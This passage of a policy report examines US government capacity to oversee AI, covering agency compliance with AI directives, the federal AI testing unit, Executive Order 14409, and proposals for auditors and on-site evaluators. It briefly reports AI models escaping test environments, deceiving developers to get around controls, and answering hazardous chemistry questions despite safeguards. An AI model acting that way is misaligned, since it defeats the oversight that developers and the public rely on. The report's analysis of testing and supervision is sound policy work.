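- Agencies responded less often when their head disagreed with the president.
- Agencies with a higher share of political appointees also responded less often.

Differences in capacity could explain the last result if political appointees are less competent managers than career officials. Kennedy calls this explanation speculative because he didn't measure competence.

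Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025), in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, come closer to testing the capacity explanation against other explanations. They examined 103 orders issued between 1988 and 2004, again looking for final rules. Agencies were more likely to respond when the order was specific and when they had the capacity to comply, and less likely when they had enough influence to refuse. Agencies better protected from presidential control also responded less to orders the White House had drafted without them.

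This suggests that capacity and clear instructions both matter, but that neither is enough if an agency can refuse without serious consequences. It might also explain why a powerful department such as Homeland Security missed a deadline that weaker agencies met. But the data end 15 years before the first AI order, and AI directives mostly require lists, plans and tests, so the results are only a rough guide to compliance with them.

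### Unclear instructions

Kennedy's findings help explain why few agencies wrote Agency AI Plans. The White House didn't say which agencies had to write one. By contrast, OMB's 2024 memorandum applied to nearly every agency, provided a template, and specified what agencies without AI should publish.

Agencies still had problems after their instructions became clearer. In its 2024 compliance plan, the Treasury complained that the definitions of covered AI uses "continue to change". Unclear rules are harder on small agencies, because a large department with many lawyers can adapt to a changing definition more easily than an agency with one technology manager.

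But the record since 2024 shows that clear instructions aren't enough. OMB's inventory form specified the fields, the web address and the date, yet five large departments still had no updated inventory on their websites shortly after the April 2026 deadline for risk controls.

### What changed between 2022 and 2024

Among the 19 CFO Act agencies in both Stanford studies, the number with a published plan rose from five in 2022 to all 19 in 2024. Wang and colleagues write in a note that the improvement is hard to attribute. The chief AI officers, the template and the White House may each have contributed.

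Too much changed at once to isolate the effects of staff, money and reporting. Biden made AI a priority, OMB appointed a director for AI, and the government's AI.gov site began to list officers and plans. Agencies got a template, a standard web address and a deadline that clearly applied to them. Public interest in AI had also surged, and the new document was easier to write because it covered an agency's own AI rather than its powers to regulate other people's.

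One way to separate these causes would be to compare agencies that had a chief AI officer with agencies that didn't. The CFO Act agencies can't be compared this way, because all 24 had an officer and all 24 published a plan. Among the 11 other large agencies, five of the nine that had publicly named an officer published a plan or statement by October 20, as did one of the two that hadn't. There is no sign here that naming an officer made the difference, but 11 agencies are too few to settle the question.

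A large increase in staff is one of the less likely causes. Biden's hiring drive was expected to bring in about 250 people by the summer of 2024, or roughly ten for each CFO Act agency if spread evenly. Only 18 agencies asked for money for their chief AI officers in the next budget. Agencies seem to have published the plans mostly with people they already had. So with attention and clear instructions, agencies can produce a document without much new capacity, but this doesn't show that they could test an AI system competently in the same way.

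### Limits of the data

The record is small. The 2022 count covers three directives, and the 2024 study mainly covers one memorandum. Checking hundreds of agencies doesn't fully solve this, because they all received the same instructions at the same time. If OMB issues its guidance late, every agency's plan is late too, so those delays are not independent failures.

Most of the evidence also comes from public documents that agencies wrote about themselves. An agency with a good communications office may look more compliant than one that did more work but published less. GAO's recommendations are a useful alternative because its auditors decide when an agency has carried them out. They are also numerous, with more than 4,800 still open across the government according to GAO's *Audit Recommendations* (2023). But GAO chooses what to audit, and it may focus on areas where it expects problems.

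*How Can Congress Improve GAO's Performance?*, a Foundation for American Innovation interview about a study of GAO, reports that agencies often need four years to implement a recommendation and that repeating it doesn't improve compliance. On that schedule, many of GAO's December 2023 AI recommendations would not be complete until late 2027. Agencies had completed four of the 35 by July 2025, which may reflect normal delay more than any particular weakness in how agencies handle AI.

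Congressional scrutiny varies with the task as well as the agency. *Participatory unilateralism* (Benn 2025) scored 1,421 executive orders by how much authority they gave agencies and how much discretion over its use. Congress held more oversight hearings when either was greater. If hearings improve compliance, some demanding tasks will look easier than they are.

Scrutiny can also lead to more money. Benn describes a 2002 hearing on a Clinton order about coral reefs, where a Democratic congressman asked whether the budget was enough and what Congress could do to help. The effects of money and supervision are also hard to separate in the four earlier technology mandates, because the year 2000 conversion had both the most money and some of the closest supervision.

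For AI directives, capacity "predicts" compliance only in the sense that the two tend to occur together. Nobody appears to have fitted a statistical model to the AI compliance record and tested it on later directives. Kennedy and Rudalevige's study and Bednar's work on rulemaking are stronger evidence that capacity matters, but they concern different tasks.

### A better test

If a rule changed at a certain agency size, comparing agencies just above and below that size could help show the rule's effect on compliance. Suppose OMB offered shared AI specialists only to agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees. An agency with 950 employees is much like one with 1,050, so a jump in compliance just below the line would probably be due to the specialists.

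The existing cutoffs don't work this way. Researchers chose the 400-employee cutoff, and the personnel office's 1,000-employee cutoff only classifies independent agencies as large. The CFO Act names the agencies it covers individually. Very few agencies are also near any of these cutoffs.

A more practical test would be a lottery in which OMB gave specialist help to half of the 51 smaller agencies in the 2024 data and none to the rest. But with about 25 agencies in each group and half of them normally complying, chance could easily produce a difference in compliance rates of up to 27 percentage points. The experiment would therefore detect only a large effect, unless OMB repeated it over several tasks or included bureaus inside departments.

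Researchers could now run another test using the 2025 staff cuts. Bureaus within the same department had the same secretary and the same instructions from OMB, but they lost different shares of their staff. Employees on probation were easiest to dismiss, so a bureau that happened to have hired many people recently was more exposed to the cuts. Researchers could use personnel records to calculate each bureau's share of recent hires in January 2025, then use that share to estimate its losses. This would partly avoid the problem that leaders may have cut the bureaus they cared about least.

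Researchers could measure compliance by checking what share of the AI systems in each bureau's privacy assessments and contracts appeared in the 2024 and 2025 inventories. If that share fell most in the bureaus with the largest number of recent hires, staffing would be the likely cause. If it changed by a similar amount across a whole department, that would point to the department's leadership or its instructions.

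## Testing frontier models

Most of the tasks so far have concerned AI that agencies use themselves. To test a frontier model before release, the government needs the company's cooperation and specialists who can judge the model's capabilities. CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that does this work, was in poor shape by late 2026. The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) describes a tiny division with $10 million a year, no permanent leader and, according to two former officials, an informal duty to report to a White House office.

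### What a test takes

Before testing an unreleased model, the government and the developer have to agree on which version the testers get, how long they may use it, how they will protect it and who may see the results. Testers may want a version with reduced safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have carried out the request. The government can test open-weight models without an agreement, because anyone can download the weights, but it usually has to wait for their release.

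The testers then need secure computers, both to protect the company's model and to contain it. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cites reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published the practices in October.

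Testing for each kind of risk requires different specialists. A security researcher can tell whether a model has found a real software flaw, but not whether its chemistry advice would work. Biology requires a third group of experts, and some of these specialists need security clearances.

The cheapest test is an automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that software can score. Even for these benchmarks, consistent methods are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a comment period on a draft guide that ran until March 31, 2026. Testers have to keep the questions out of the model's training data. They also have to give the model enough time and suitable tools, or a low score may only reflect a weak test.

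Testers measure "uplift", how much better people do with a model than without it, because a benchmark score doesn't show how much the model would help a person. Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed at a harmless stand-in task with ordinary web search, and 25 of another 100 succeed with the model's help. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25 points, so the testers still wouldn't know whether the model helped a little or a lot. CAISSI is working on the method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft until February 22, 2027.

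According to ExecutiveGov, another NIST guide distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from its likely accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. A model that answers 402 of 600 questions correctly scores exactly 67 percent on that test. If the questions are a random sample of the wider range, the standard error is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600), or about 1.9 percentage points. The model's accuracy across that range is then probably between 63 and 71 percent, so a rival that scores 65 percent may be just as capable.

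Finally, an official with the power to act has to know which results call for action, but the government began restricting models before it had settled how to test them. In June 2026 it used export control law to restrict an Anthropic model that customers were already using. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an Amazon report about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, apparently prompted the decision. The article found no formal testing process or agreed threshold behind the decision. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)).

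### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within NIST. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* dates the appointment of the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, to February 2024 and the institute's initial $10 million budget to March. By December 2024, more than 280 organizations had joined its consortium. Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available for testing before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. The US institute and its British counterpart also jointly tested an unreleased model in 2024.

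Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the unit in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), removing "safety" from its name. Its priorities also changed. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists five focus areas, three of which concern the adoption of American AI or competition with China. The other two are the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries.

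By October 2026 the unit had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with Trump's order on terminology. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial systems.

On May 5, 2026, Commerce announced new testing agreements between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The agreements cover research and tests before and after release. Commerce had also renegotiated the older partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships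 With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Later in May, the announcement disappeared from the government's website. Commerce and the White House did not immediately respond when asked why (Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*).

The unit also has research agreements with the company Scale AI and the nonprofit OpenMined, and it has agreed to help GSA evaluate models for USAi, a platform that offers AI tools to federal agencies.

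The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that its budget was $10 million a year, the same as in March 2024, although the number of large developers offering models has risen from two to five. Assuming very roughly that a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overhead, $10 million would cover at most 40 people, and hiring that many would leave nothing for computing.

The testing unit's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Khanna writes that many people blame his removal on the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Since then NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been the unit's acting director.

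Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the AI testing unit. In October the White House planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to a report by The Information, which cited a White House official. By late November, Cairncross's office was about to get an interim head.

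### What the unit stopped publishing

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the unit. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, officials including Cairncross had told the unit to stop publishing its reports on models. On June 26, Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios asking them to let the unit publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and steer companies away from insecure Chinese models.

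NIST has continued to release some of the unit's work, so the Associated Press's statement in November that the unit had stopped publishing its research is too broad.

| Date in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|
| May 1 | Evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| After June 16 | Assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 |
| July | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities, with the UK AI Security Institute |
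| After August 14 | Report on the Chinese model GLM-5.3 |
| October | Practices for handling incidents, with CISA and the NSA |
| November 24 | Draft guide to measuring uplift |

All four models are Chinese and open-weight, so the government can test them without a company's permission and has a political reason to publicize their faults. The only test of an unreleased model on NIST's list dates from 2024. The limits therefore seem to have mainly affected work that outsiders can't repeat. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and check CAISI's findings, but few people outside a company can examine its models before release.

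The unit's reports on Chinese models may also have become narrower. Under Trump's 2025 AI action plan, the unit was supposed to study these models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna cites reports that its latest evaluations leave out this analysis. The phrase "as appropriate" makes it hard to say that anyone has disobeyed the plan, but the White House does appear to have discouraged the unit from doing something the president had asked for, a problem that more staff wouldn't solve.

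### What Executive Order 14409 requires

A week before the Journal's report, Trump had signed an order that gave the main role in judging frontier models to the NSA, the Defense Department's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee, the concern behind the order is that advanced models can find unknown software flaws, write programs to exploit them and carry out complex cyber operations with little human help.

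The table summarizes the tasks with deadlines in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), counted from June 2, 2026.

| Task | Responsible | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cyber defense of national security systems first | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 |
| Do the same for the military's information systems | Defense Department | July 2 |
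| Issue directives to protect civilian agencies' systems, and help states and critical infrastructure get security tools | CISA | July 2 |
| Form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs | Treasury | July 2 |
| Check whether existing grants can support AI tools that detect software flaws | OMB | July 2 |
| Expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force | OPM | August 1 |
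| Develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, set a threshold and design a voluntary framework for developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 |

A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting CISA's director, Kratsios, Cairncross and others. The order doesn't mention the Commerce Department's testing unit. Commerce has only the right to be consulted, through NIST's director, on the tests and the framework.

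The threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order leaves testing for chemical and biological risks to other arrangements, including CAISI's agreements with developers.

Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. They can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before release. The order sets no minimum wait before the public gets the model. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window.

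Thirty days may be enough to run existing tests, but it is probably too short to design a new one or recruit people for an uplift study. The government would therefore have to prepare most of its tests before it knew what the next model could do.

The order says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Its implementation depends on available appropriations, so agencies have to begin the work with existing budgets. The order does not require public progress reports.

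### The unpublished framework

On Monday, August 3, the White House said it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The next day, White House staff went over the finished version with industry, including Nvidia.

The White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies, according to three people familiar with the discussions (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). One reaction was "baffling," quoted in the headline of *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. It was also unpublished on October 13, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions*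 (2026) that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it.

The White House may well have met its deadline, since companies met to review the document. But outsiders can't check whether it contains the confidentiality, security and intellectual property terms the order called for. Stanford's trackers had the same difficulty in 2024 with the safety test results that developers were supposed to report to Commerce.

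The secrecy also makes it hard to judge how voluntary the framework is. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. The order's text contradicts this, but the two restrictions in June suggest that a company could face consequences for releasing a model against the government's wishes. Publishing the framework might settle the question if it states what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

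### Reasons for secrecy

The case for classifying the cyber tests is strong. If the questions became public, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would lose their value. If the threshold were known, a company could aim just below it. Attackers could also learn from detailed results which model to use and what to use it for. Developers have trade secrets to protect in unreleased products. Budd, who wants more to be published, accepts that adversaries may try to steal American models or tamper with their data, and he praises the NSA's expertise.

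These reasons apply less well to the framework, which the order does not classify. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified didn't oblige the government to "broadcast" it. That is legally true, but describing how a company submits a model, who decides and how long they have would reveal little about the tests. Companies outside the meetings need that information to plan their releases. The government could also publish the date of each test, the types of risk it covered and whether officials asked for changes, without releasing the test questions.

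A classified test also needs someone to check it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, while federal agencies still make the final decision. The centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Involving them would take time, which matters when the whole window is 30 days. They also work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

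### Who controls the findings

Critics who spoke to the Associated Press worried that White House control would politicize decisions about cyber and biological risks, and that officials might soften findings to suit the industry. The AP article contrasts AI with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the results and set national standards. An AI company's bad test result may now be known only to the company and the White House.

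Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since presidential attention sped up OMB's overdue AI guidance. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the unit tests, has also asked policymakers to give the unit more money, but outside support hasn't been enough so far.

The James Madison Institute argues that formal power to hold back a model would tempt every later administration to misuse it. It prefers that companies voluntarily give the Commerce unit their models a few weeks before release. That would avoid a licensing office, but it wouldn't protect the testers from political pressure. The unit was working under voluntary agreements when officials told it to stop publishing and when it lost two directors within four months.

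The known interventions concern publication and personnel, not test results. But outsiders would find it very hard to detect an altered result, because reports on unreleased models are no longer public.

### Sharing the work

NIST has been looking for ways to test more models without a much larger staff. In July 2026 it introduced AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses private test data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Good test data are expensive to prepare, but testers can reuse them on many models. Keeping the data private makes it less likely that a model was trained on the answers. Staff still have to replace leaked data and add new areas as models improve.

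The other approach is to let a company build the test. DualChem, which Scale AI released on October 28, 2026, is the first benchmark from its research agreement with the Commerce unit. It has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The government chose the subject, and Scale contributed its experience in building tests, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

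Scale tested about 30 frontier models. A typical model answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent. The models' assessments of how serious a question's risks were often differed from those of experts. Even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question, they usually answered it. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but didn't find that pattern.

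DualChem's results help identify where safeguards are weak. They don't establish how much a model would help a novice, because DualChem scores only the model's answers. That would require an uplift study, which compares people working with and without the model.

Tests can take a long time to build. Scale and the government announced their partnership in February 2025, and its first benchmark came out 20 months later. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could easily repeat the process in other fields. Scale has a reason to be optimistic because it sells testing services, but a second benchmark should be quicker now that the two sides have worked together.

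Fenkell also said that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. Outside help can therefore save the unit much of the work of writing questions and running tests, but the unit still needs its own chemists to judge whether a contractor's test measures the right thing.

### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with far more money. The Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies that the British institute has roughly $80 million a year. At the same assumed cost of $250,000 per specialist, that would pay for up to 320 people instead of 40, or a smaller staff with plenty of computing. The difference in funding doesn't reflect the amount of work, since most of the companies whose models both institutes want to test are in the United States.

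The British institute also replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, but the two have continued to work together. Besides the joint test in 2024, they examined Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Joint tests let the smaller American unit draw on British staff and equipment, and let each side check the other's methods.

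It is unclear whether they can keep doing this with unreleased American models. The White House has not said whether foreign governments can be "trusted partners", and Britain did not respond when Axios asked. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with any other government. If it does, the Commerce unit would lose its better-funded partner for the tests that are hardest for outsiders to repeat.

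## Supervising AI companies

Testing a model before release usually depends on the company's consent. Supervision lets officials check a company's conduct without needing its consent. It ranges from reading a company's reports to blocking its products and fining it, and more forceful supervision takes more legal authority and more expert staff.

Three proposals in Congress would give this work to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. They are the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, the MONITOR Act from Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and the SAFE AI Act from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. None had become law by early December 2026.

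### Receiving reports

Biden's 2023 order required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) to report on training and safety tests.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, was responsible for collecting the reports. It ran a pilot survey of developers in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Under the proposal, companies above the threshold would notify the bureau every quarter of current and planned training runs. The bureau would then send questions, which the companies would have 30 days to answer.

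The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. Four notices from each would make at most 60 a year, which a few analysts could handle. But the bureau took more than ten months after Biden's order to propose the rule, and had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The quarterly reports never began. Commerce didn't publish the survey results, so outsiders can't tell what it learned.

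To receive reports, an agency needs the legal power to demand them, secure storage, and staff who notice when one is missing or incomplete. A short deadline for urgent reports helps only if someone at the agency is on duty to read them and knows whom to call. Trahan introduced an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in a June draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Incidents included the theft of model weights and some cases in which a model deceived its developer to get around controls.

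California already collects incident reports under a 2025 state law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that how the state carries out that law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

### Checking what companies report

Even a simple figure can be hard to check. Suppose a company trains a model for 60 days on 50,000 chips, each of which can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips run at 40 percent of their capacity, the total is:

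50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

The company would have to report the run. If the chips ran at 31 percent of capacity, however, the total would be about 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which is below the reporting threshold. An inspector could estimate the number of chips from purchase records or electricity use, but would need the company's own logs to learn how much of their capacity was used.

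Safety results are harder to check because the inspector has to rerun the test on the same version of the model. That requires model access and the kinds of specialists CAISI has few of.

An inspector who reads only what a company submits can't find what it left out. Auditors have the same problem with agencies' AI inventories. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations wrote that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). To find such incidents, a regulator needs the right to see internal records and interview employees, and staff who know what to ask for.

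### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has so far relied on companies' promises. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that technology companies signed a separate accord with the White House on September 29, 2026, the day Trump told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

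The accord set no dates for its four commitments. The companies agreed on dates at a December 3 meeting with the White House's AI task force. The table follows Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
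| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. This is a sensible aim after a year in which AI agents broke out of test environments.

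The December tasks are appointments and announcements, the kinds of tasks federal agencies also completed on short notice. They are useful first steps, but a company can hire an auditor on December 31 without giving them anything to examine. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards due in January are internal, so one company's minimum may be much weaker than another's.

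No agency is assigned to check the results on the announced dates. The obvious candidate is the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump announced on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leader Trump named was Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Ferguson is now one of three vice chairs, with Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon technology official, and Scott Kupor, the director of OPM.

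The group adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due around February 1, the day after the companies' last deadline.

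The task force's leaders have enough influence to persuade six companies to meet, but each leader also runs another organization or a large part of one. Judging six audits would require technical staff who can spend weeks on each. CAISI has some technical staff, but they already have to carry out its testing agreements.

Unlike the other agencies, the FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so it could pursue a company that publicly claimed an audit it never had. But it would have to show that the claim was false or misleading, which is difficult when the claim is vague. It would have little basis for acting against a company that said nothing publicly about its audit.

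### Accrediting outside auditors

If private auditors do the detailed work, the government can concentrate on deciding who is qualified. The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how much work this leaves for the regulator. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of outside check:

- A large developer, with at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own published safety framework.
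- A very large developer, with at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess continuously whether its safeguards were good enough.

The regulator would write the licensing rules, examine applicants, read their reports and revoke licenses. It would need staff who know both AI testing and auditing, because officials who couldn't carry out an assessment themselves would struggle to recognize a bad one.

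Supporters argue that private firms have more expertise and capacity than a government office. According to Policy Gradients, a Foundation for American Innovation publication, the bill uses that expertise and capacity, along with competition between firms, while Commerce sets the licensing criteria. Private firms can also offer higher pay, hire outside the federal process and change their tests without waiting for a new regulation. This is a strong practical argument, given how long agencies take to recruit technologists.

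The standard in the July bill is a problem, though, because a verifier would have to decide whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Engineers can help estimate the risk, but how much danger the public should accept is a political question. The June draft left that decision to the government. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favor of that draft, praised it for having officials rather than companies define acceptable risk.

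An auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a conflict of interest, because unfavorable findings might lose it the next contract. A draft bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress would partly address this by letting developers pay their evaluators only if the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would ban a bonus for a favorable report, but an evaluator could still lose next year's work over an unfavorable one. The July FRONTIER Act called for conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly GAO report on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry, though GAO could only warn Congress about a problem, not fix it.

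The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that AI developers should not choose their own auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each job. A firm that reported problems would still get its next assignment, because the developer would have no role in assigning it. The memo compares this arrangement to the auditing of public companies, where an independent board under government oversight supervises the accountants.

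Assigning the auditors is the best part of the proposal because it directly addresses the incentive. The fees are less convincing because they would be voluntary, and the developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join. Congress could fix this by making participation mandatory.

Political pressure would be harder to remove. The memo favors private auditors partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and an administration that could influence it could influence which firms got accredited.

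### The aviation precedent

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on manufacturers' staff for decades. Under its current program, a company's employees review designs and sign approvals on the FAA's behalf. The company pays them, and the FAA supervises them and decides which approvals to handle itself. This lets the FAA certify far more aircraft parts than its own engineers could examine.

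Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and exposed the program's weaknesses. In both crashes, flight control software pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change when they certified the plane. Only a few dozen FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf.

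A House Transportation Committee investigation published in September 2020 found that some of these employees had known about safety concerns that didn't reach the FAA. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents reported feeling undue pressure.

Congress changed the program in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it, manufacturers may not interfere with their work, and companies must disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA also took back from Boeing the task of issuing final safety certificates for new planes, starting with the 737 MAX in 2019 and adding the 787 in 2022.

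Despite these reforms, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and listed ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing cause. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some certificates, with the company and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks.

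AI verifiers would work for outside firms, so a developer couldn't pressure them as directly as Boeing could its own staff. In other ways, Commerce would start from a weaker position than the FAA, which had experienced engineers, a long record of accident investigations and an established power to withhold certificates. Even so, the FAA missed a late change to one piece of software. AI developers change their models all the time, so much would depend on which changes count as "substantial." The July FRONTIER Act would have required the regulator to define the term.

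### Placing staff inside companies

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Internal use matters because a developer may run a powerful model for months before the public hears of it.

Evaluators on site could ask an engineer about an odd result the same day, and they might notice a problem that nobody had reported. The government already places inspectors on site in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and moves them after several years so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

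AI evaluators would need a legal right to enter companies' premises, access to unreleased models and, in some cases, security clearances. Rules would also need to bar them from owning shares in the companies they inspected or leaving to work there straight away. Recruitment would be hardest, because those companies would want to hire the same people. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for a stronger federal testing center, lists special hiring authority and competitive pay among its main requirements.

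Placing five evaluators at each of the six companies in the accord would require 30 people. At roughly $250,000 per specialist, the estimate used earlier for CAISSI, they would cost $7.5 million a year, or three-quarters of CAISSI's reported budget. Computing and staff to review the evaluators' findings would cost extra.

The bill, which uses CAISI's old name, would give the unit another demanding job. CAISI could require companies to state limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them, and to stay within those limits. To enforce a limit on growth, evaluators would have to test a model's abilities repeatedly, with results that remained comparable as the model improved. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check.

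### Approving releases

*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Commerce required export licenses for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. Export controls let Commerce act quickly against a single company without a licensing law, but Congress wrote them to control what leaves the country, not to decide whether a product is safe.

The MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system requiring approval of every advanced model before release. Private verification organizations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER, but officials would have to decide on every model, including those that raised no concerns. If the office had too few people, it would either delay releases or approve models without reading the evidence properly.

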